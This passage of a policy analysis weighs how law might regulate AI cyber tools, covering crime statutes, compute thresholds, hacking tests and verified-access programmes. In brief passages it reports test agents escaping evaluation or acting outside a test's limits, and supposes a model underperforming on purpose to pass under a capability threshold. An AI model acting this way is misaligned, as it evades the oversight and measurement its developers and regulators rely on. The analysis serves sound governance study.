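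A low share of a much larger total can still mean more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, 100,000 recorded flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers use, compared with about 900 of last year's 48,150 at the early 2025 rate. Google's narrower count of exploited flaws also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 by the end of August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Google's analysts think attackers may be using language models to compare software before and after a repair and build exploits from the difference. If so, attackers should be getting faster, but Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited by the US cybersecurity agency has stayed between two and five days since 2022. Their figures stop with flaws published in mid-July, before most of the autumn surge.

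None of these counts measures how many attackers used AI, which is the figure that matters for AI rules. Attackers can exploit a flaw with or without AI, whether or not AI was used to find it. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 shows that attackers can rely heavily on AI, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common this is among attacks in general.

### What computer crime law covers

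Five laws apply whether or not a tool contains AI:

| Law | What it covers | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | Intentional break-ins, damage through code, extortion and trade in passwords | After an attack, or on an attempt or conspiracy |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 (2001) | Making, selling or possessing tools primarily meant for hacking offences, with intent that someone use them for that | Before an attack |
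| EU Directive 2013/40 | Hacking offences, and making or selling such tools with the same intent | Before or after an attack |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Much the same offences, with tools in Article 11 | 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and then through national law |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Security of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Before sale and while the maker supports the product |

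The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers worms well. It makes it a crime to knowingly send out a program and thereby intentionally damage other people's computers. A first offender faces up to ten years in prison, or longer if the attack kills or seriously injures someone. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The law fully covered the alleged conduct, but Russia has not handed the officers over, and an AI rule would have had the same problem.

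Writing a worm is not by itself a crime under the act. Prosecutors have to connect the author to an attack, an attempt or a shared plan. Victims can sue the attacker, but the act bars lawsuits over negligent software design, so a hacked hospital could not use it to sue a developer whose model made the break-in easy.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty open to countries worldwide, requires members to criminalise making and selling attack tools if the tool was designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences and the maker or seller intends it to be used for them. The article exempts authorised testing, which protects the makers of scripted attack kits such as Metasploit. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court interpreted the national version similarly, holding that the law does not cover a program merely because it could be used for crime.

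The two conditions divide AI tools by purpose in a way that no definition of AI does:

- A seller who tunes a small model for break-ins and advertises it on criminal forums, as the seller of WormGPT did, probably meets both.
- A company that publishes a general or defensive model meets neither, even if criminals use it.
- A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result as a protest against censorship may have adapted it for all kinds of requests. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that the person wanted anyone to commit a hacking offence.

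Countries can opt out of most of Article 6. The United States joined the convention in 2006 but reserved the right not to apply the article to tools for damaging data or disrupting systems, such as destructive worms. EU Directive 2013/40 leaves member states less freedom. They must punish people who make or sell such tools with criminal intent, except in minor cases, and set a maximum sentence of at least three years for using one against a significant number of systems. If the attack causes serious damage, the maximum must be at least five years. Unlike the convention, the directive doesn't list simple possession as an offence.

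Under the directive, a company is also liable if a manager's poor supervision let an employee commit one of these offences for the company's benefit. This doesn't cover the escaped test agents, because the rule still requires a person who committed an offence on purpose. An agent is not a person in law, and the engineers who started the evaluation intended a test. The US act likewise punishes reckless damage only if someone intentionally broke in.

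The UN convention would mainly extend this model to countries outside the Budapest treaty. It repeats the intent requirement and the exemption for authorised testing, so it adds little on AI.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only law in the table that doesn't depend on anyone's intent. It applies to the makers of the products that attackers break into. Their software must have no known exploitable flaws when they sell it, and they must normally provide security updates for at least five years. From 11 September 2026, they must give early warning of a flaw under attack within 24 hours of learning about it. Most of the act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

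These duties would have helped only partly in 2017. Microsoft had fixed the EternalBlue flaw in newer versions of Windows before the leak, but many users had not installed the update, and Maersk still ran some servers on Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. The act doesn't require customers to install updates. The maker of the Ukrainian tax program had left a server without updates for four years. The act addresses that weakness, but only for products on the EU market.

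The act also covers security tools, but it doesn't regulate the harm they can do to others. A company that sells an attack kit in the EU must make sure that intruders can't take over the kit. Intrusion detectors are on a list of important products that need an outside assessment, whether an analyst writes their rules or software derives them from data. The act therefore puts the two log-in detectors that the AI Act separates in the same class.

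Free software that nobody sells commercially is largely exempt from the act, and this exemption matters more as AI finds more flaws. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that outside programs reported in bulk, compared with 58 to 94% when the finders chose their reports carefully. Some maintainers are volunteers, and the act can't make them work faster.

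### What does section 4 of the executive order add?

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 gives priority to prosecuting hackers who use AI, and also covers anyone who uses AI during a break-in "to further any other crime". It names three existing statutes, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. It creates no new offences, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

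The lack of a definition of AI therefore can't affect who is guilty. Someone who encrypts a hospital's records for ransom faces the same maximum sentence whether they use a scripted attack kit or a frontier agent, and they can't avoid conviction by arguing about whether the tool was AI.

The definition can affect which cases prosecutors take first. The order sets no minimum for how much AI an intruder must use for a case to get priority. If the attacker with the scripted kit asked a chatbot to polish the ransom note, that person also used AI to further extortion, so the case gets priority. As more criminals use chatbots for everyday writing, the priority will cover more cases and become less useful for choosing among them. Prosecutors could also put off the case of an attacker who released a worm without any AI to pursue someone who did far less damage.

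The availability of evidence may also skew the choice. A company that runs a closed model can keep records of its users' requests, as Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign shows. An intruder who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such records, so investigators may never learn that the break-in involved AI. The priority would then fall most often on people who used commercial services, where the provider can already block them and call the police.

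### Which gaps are left?

Other laws cover destructive scripted malware about as well as any law can. The remaining problems are catching the people who write it and getting users to install security patches, and classifying worms as AI would not solve either problem.

Small and specialised models leave a moderate gap. If the maker has a criminal purpose, European law can apply before an attack, while US law generally requires a link to one. If the maker has no criminal purpose, as with a company that publishes a bug finder, no law in the table restricts what the model can do. That is tolerable as long as such models stay as far behind as they were in the Windows test, and defenders benefit from them too.

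Modified open-weight models leave a larger gap because few laws apply between a model's release and the first crime committed with it. Prosecutors can pursue someone who attacks a hospital with a modified model, but they usually can't pursue the developer or the person who removed the safeguards.

The gap is widest for models that a developer uses before release, because the criminal laws require an intent that the developer lacks and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products on the market. A victim could still sue for ordinary negligence, but would have to show that the developer's precautions were unreasonable, and most of the evidence for that would be in the developer's files.

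## Is there a better way to draw the line?

Lawmakers could decide which cyber tools to regulate by technique, training compute, measured ability, function, or who uses the tool and for what. These options can be compared by whether they cover the dangerous tools, let developers predict whether a tool will be regulated, are hard to evade, and will last as technology changes. These four criteria often conflict. For example, publishing a hacking test helps honest developers predict whether their model will be regulated, but it also helps dishonest ones avoid regulation by training a model to fail the test. The ratings below are judgements.

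| Basis for the line | Covers dangerous tools? | Predictable? | Hard to evade? | Lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Misses worms, includes spam filters | Mostly, except for search software and regression | Not for simple tools | Yes |
| Training compute | Large models only | Yes, even before training | Fairly | Only with frequent revision |
| Measured ability | Best for models, if the test is realistic | Poorly, especially if secret | Partly | Until models outgrow the test |
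| Function, as on export lists | Scripted tools too, unless published | Mostly | Publication is a way out | Yes |
| Use and user | Only if somebody controls access | For users, poorly | Depends on identity checks | Yes |

### Naming the risk instead of defining AI

Schuett argues that lawmakers should set a law's scope by naming the causes of the risk they want to reduce, instead of using the term "AI". He sorts these causes into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. For example, a law against biased policing could cover facial recognition systems built with supervised learning and used by police, so nobody applying it would have to decide what AI is.

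He recommends combining these elements because each is too crude alone. A law on machines that can move physical objects, for example, would treat a vending machine like an industrial robot. Schuett also answers the objection that courts routinely deal with vague words, arguing that "AI" is vaguer than most legal terms and that leaving the question to judges only changes who has to solve it. The EU's experience supports the second argument, since no court has issued a binding interpretation of the AI Act's definition nearly two years after it began to apply.

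Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that there is a right definition of robots or AI. Their examples include a California law on social media bots, whose wording might count a smartphone as a bot, and federal vehicle standards that presume a human driver and so might exclude automated drivers that are safer than humans. They advise lawmakers to regulate behaviour instead of things wherever possible. If the law must single out robots, they prefer that courts decide case by case, using functional criteria. They want any remaining definition to be short-lived and written by regulators, who can change it faster than a legislature can.

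Computer crime law already regulates behaviour, but it mostly applies after an attack. Rules meant to prevent attacks, such as a duty to test a product before release or get a licence before exporting it, must define in advance which products they cover, though they don't have to define AI to do so.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* also argues that definitions based on the current forms of robots will soon be obsolete, but its solution is to offer legislators a detailed classification with ready-made definitions. Shared wording would help a company that sells in many places, but not with two log-in detectors that apply the same rule and differ only in who wrote the rule.

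Schuett's method could produce a better line for cyber tools. Suppose a law covered software that finds and exploits flaws in other people's computers without a person approving each target. It would cover the worm and the frontier agent, but not the malware classifier or an attack kit whose user picks each target. That matches the danger better than any definition of AI does. But a maker could evade this law by adding a button that approves a thousand targets at once. The law would also need an exception for authorised testing.

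The line is also less clear for a general model. Schuett rates definitions based on capabilities as precise because many capabilities are binary: a machine either can move objects or it can't. Hacking ability is a matter of degree, and a general model may have it without being designed for it. Lawmakers therefore need some measure of the model's capability, either test results or, less directly, training compute.

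### Training compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for drawing the line by compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which is impossible for a test score. It costs little to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Cutting compute to stay below a threshold generally makes the model worse, which discourages evasion. Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

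They concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but none of these links is exact. They would therefore use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would use tests and risk assessments to decide what safeguards a developer needs.

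The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published the best-known critique in the same year. She argues that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for. Her objection is strong against a law that bans models above a certain size, but weaker against one that only requires their developers to notify a regulator. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly accepts that compute is a poor basis for restricting how companies deploy models, but argues that registration places little burden on developers and gives governments a much better view of the field.

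Later evidence has strengthened parts of Hooker's case, partly because compute used after training can improve a model's results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a developer can do this without adding any training compute, by letting a model reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could raise a model below a threshold to the level of models above it. Counting this compute toward the threshold would be difficult because the total depends on how each customer uses the model. However, the same paper notes that a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in such compute. DeepSeek's model reached a similar plateau in the Windows test.

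Improvements made after the main training run cause a similar problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They suggest a roughly tenfold safety margin and did not expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations. That expectation is less certain now because developers have since begun to rely on long reinforcement learning runs to teach models to reason. Distillation and tuning weaken the threshold further. Tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

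Falling costs create the opposite problem, because the threshold comes to include too many models. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend held from mid-2024, the $7 million run would cost about

$7 million × 2^(−2.5/2.1) = $3 million

by the end of 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. These are median projections from 2025, so the true numbers could differ a lot. But if the AI Office still had 40 people working on safety, each would have about four models to supervise.

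Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable, or lower it to keep pace with more efficient training. Heim and Koessler also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying a factor of ten below the largest model. The unused US export entry for model weights had a similar design, with a threshold that rose with the best published model, according to the National Law Review. Companies could work out for themselves whether their models were covered or rely on technical opinions from government bodies. An automatic threshold saves legislators time, but older models drop out of the rules as it rises, even if they can still break into a poorly defended hospital.

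Developers could also evade compute limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers limits on how many chips a company may link together, and points out that a developer could split one training run into smaller tasks that each stay within the limit. A developer could similarly defeat a check on total compute by spreading its training across several cloud providers, unless somebody added up the providers' records.

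For cyber tools, compute is useful as an early warning almost only for the largest models. The models that broke into AISI's hardest network came from a company with enormous computing resources, so a compute threshold would very probably have flagged them before anyone tested their hacking ability. Early warning matters because agents have already escaped during testing, before any duty that starts at release would apply.

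### How a hacking test could set the line

Testing a model's abilities is a better measure of its danger than counting operations. To base a legal threshold on such a test, a regulator would choose the exercises and, just as importantly, the conditions under which the model attempts them, then decide what score triggers a duty.

Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least 60 of 100 hacking exercises. A developer tests its model with nothing but a basic command line, and the model has a 25% chance of solving each exercise in one attempt. With a debugger, a program that translates compiled code into readable form and a file for notes, the chance rises to 45%. If the tester allows three attempts and counts an exercise as solved when any of them works, the expected score is

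100 × (1 − (1 − p)^3),

where p is the chance of success in one attempt:

| Set-up | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25 | 58 |
| Model with tools | 45 | 83 |

The model is the same throughout, but its expected score exceeds 60 only when it has both better tools and more attempts. An attacker would use both, because a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm unless a defender notices it. The example assumes that all the exercises are equally hard and that the attempts are independent. Real exercises vary in difficulty, and more attempts help little with the hardest ones, so repetition would raise the score less.

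Chance can also decide which side of the line a model falls on. A model with an expected score of 58 would score 60 or more in over a third of tests. A developer could run the test several times and submit the most favorable result, so the law would have to specify who runs the test and how many times.

A legislature could require the regulator to test models with the tools, attempts and money available to a serious attacker. A spending limit is probably better than a fixed number of attempts, because attackers also think in terms of cost. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against AISI's hardest network, three attempts would cost about $500, which is little for a criminal gang. But a fixed budget buys more computation each year, so a model could cross the line without changing.

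Realistic testing also has risks. OpenAI (2026) explained that some outside evaluations deliberately use special configurations and lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. Two testing partners had found incidents in which models acted outside a test's intended limits. A law that requires thorough testing must therefore also require secure test environments.

### Uncertain scores, easy tests and secret lines

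Even a developer with full access to its model may not know which side of a line the model falls on. In August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" tier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Three weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access". The model probably had these abilities all along, and the company needed time to find them.

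Lawmakers have to decide what happens while it is unclear whether a model has a dangerous ability. If duties start only once somebody proves the model has it, the developer has a reason to test slowly. If duties start when nobody can rule it out, some harmless models will be delayed needlessly, but the developer has a reason to test quickly. The first rule suits penalties, and the second suits precautions such as limiting access.

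OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets different duties for different capability levels. At "High", the company must sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model. At "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A law built on that idea could apply to AI agents that escape during testing, which most release-based rules miss. The weakness is that the company makes these decisions itself. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board provides oversight.

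Tests also become too easy, and even AISI's hardest network is now too easy for the best models. A test that every new model passes can no longer show which is more dangerous, but it can still show that a model is dangerous enough for a given duty. For example, if a law covers models that can break into a network like a regional hospital's, a test of that ability still shows whether a model is covered, even when every new model passes. The number of regulated models rises, as it does with a fixed compute threshold, and the regulator has more work.

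Heim and Koessler object that companies can game ability tests more easily than a count of training operations. A developer could choose favourable tests, or build a model that does badly on the test while keeping the skill. The model itself might underperform on purpose. Heim and Koessler rate training compute as hard to evade and ability tests as low to medium in resistance to evasion, though the tests track risk better.

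Keeping the test secret, as with the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409, limits some of this gaming but leaves developers unable to predict the result. A regulator could publish the types of exercise, the permitted tools, the budget and the passing score, and keep only the exercises secret. A developer could then build a practice test and roughly estimate its score. A dishonest company could still aim below the published passing score, so the regulator would need the right to run the test itself on a version without safeguards.

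### Checking the user instead of the tool

Attackers and defenders need many of the same abilities, so another approach is to give those abilities only to people who can show that they do legitimate work. The two leading US developers already do this voluntarily.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first group of roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more. OpenAI chose a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed checks.

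Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its ordinary models block most cyber work, and approved users get fewer restrictions. The company's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets out three levels in December 2026:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
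| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business records, secure log-ins |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing work, background checks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government |

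Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Users must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A firm needs separate approval to serve its own clients, and Anthropic currently considers only products that don't let customers direct the model or see its raw output.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme also has levels, called Blue and Red. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August that approved users would get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests for authorised research. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it kept the model's full cyber abilities for a limited group. OpenAI checks account security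 as well as identity. According to Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, individual members had to protect their accounts with a hardware passkey by 1 September or return to ordinary access. This matters because a thief who took over an approved account would inherit its permissions.

A law could build on these programmes by requiring a company whose model passes a hacking test to verify users before relaxing the model's safeguards. This would distinguish between two uses of the same model, which no test of the model can do. Verification is also unlikely to become outdated, because it doesn't depend on how the model works.

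The main objections concern who gets left out and who decides. A testing firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor credit for a published flaw can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and has at least two certified testers. A skilled person who works alone can't apply for that level. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. That is normal for a private contract, but a legal requirement would need published standards and a way to appeal.

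Checks can also let in the wrong people. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can offer a recent credit for finding a flaw as one form of evidence. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so a criminal front company could earn such a credit with little effort and without cheating. Anthropic says that meeting one of its requirements doesn't guarantee approval. It also monitors users afterwards, which probably matters more than the application.

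Verification has no effect on models that people run themselves. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (July 2026) reported that some security researchers were leaving the restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. The report gives no reliable count, and both companies behind the American models have since expanded access. Still, checks that are too strict send defenders to weaker tools that attackers can also use.

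It is also unclear how much verified access improves security. Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Somebody still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and persuade users to install it. Money may help. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services.

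### An exception for reporting flaws

Lawmakers could also protect defensive work by exempting certain activities instead of approving certain people. The export rules already exempt vulnerability disclosure, and a law on frontier models could do something similar, for example by letting anyone use a restricted model to find and confirm a flaw and report it to the people responsible for fixing it.

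Suppose a volunteer in Poland maintains a free program that reads image files. She asks a model to write a short program that proves a flaw is real, then sends it to the other maintainers. The exception would cover her even without an employer, certificate or accreditation, but it would not cover someone who used the same proof to break into a company that hadn't installed the fix.

Under the export rules, a researcher knows who will receive the information when she sends it. A model's provider has to decide whether to answer before any report exists, and an attacker can promise to report a flaw as easily as the volunteer can, so the exception would work better as a defence for the user than as an instruction to the provider. Anthropic's programme combines the two approaches to deal with this problem. Its approval for internal use includes independent bug hunting and coordinated disclosure,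 but the researcher has to apply first.

### Combining the tests

No single test meets all four criteria, so the better proposals use several in sequence. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute as a simple but imprecise way to select models for closer attention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and can't replace each other. It argues that compute should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, but that capability and risk can inform that decision.

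If a model must meet every condition to be covered by the rules, missing any one exempts it, as the minimum size in Biden's order exempted small models. If any one condition is enough, the rules miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones. A sensible compromise is to require only one condition and keep the first duty light. A developer would have to notify the regulator if its model exceeded a compute threshold or if credible tests showed serious hacking ability. Only models that then showed that ability in a realistic test would need stronger safeguards, including checks on users.

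This approach would include a specialised bug-finding model that the EU's rules for general-purpose models leave out. It would burden a small developer more than a compute threshold alone does, because someone would have to test its model. It would be fairer for the regulator to pay for that testing. The approach would not cover worms or attack kits, which export lists and criminal law deal with better.

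Mayer Brown suggested in June 2026 that Commerce could use export category 0Y521 to publish technical parameters for AI models of concern. BIS created this category (0D521 for software, 0E521 for technology) for sensitive items that don't yet fit a permanent entry. An entry normally lasts a year, with limited extensions, while BIS decides on permanent treatment. Commerce used the category in 2020 for certain software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial images.

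For example, an entry might cover any unpublished model that solves at least 60 of the 100 exercises in the earlier test, with the stated tools, three attempts and no safeguards. Every developer could read the entry, unlike the letter to Anthropic, and the same threshold would apply to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The expiry date fits Casey and Lemley's advice that regulators write definitions for the short term. BIS could state in the entry whether a model counts as software or technology, though a court might still question whether it is either.

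The proposal has serious weaknesses. When BIS created the category, it said it would not publish additions as proposals first, because advance notice to exporters could harm national security. According to the law firm Arent Fox, technical advisory committees appeared to be industry's only way to comment beforehand. A developer could therefore learn of a new threshold on the day it took effect, perhaps after investing in a model that exceeded it. The entry would also require a licence for almost every country, so it would cut off foreign defenders unless BIS added exceptions for them.

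Publishing parameters would not settle whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export. If it isn't, the entry would control transfers of a model's weights but not remote use, which was the main concern in June. The entry also would not apply to published models. BIS said it meant the category to be consistent with the rules on foreign availability, which concern whether buyers can get an equivalent product elsewhere. Open models have trailed closed ones by months on many cyber tasks, so an entry based on a fixed score could lose much of its purpose within its first year.
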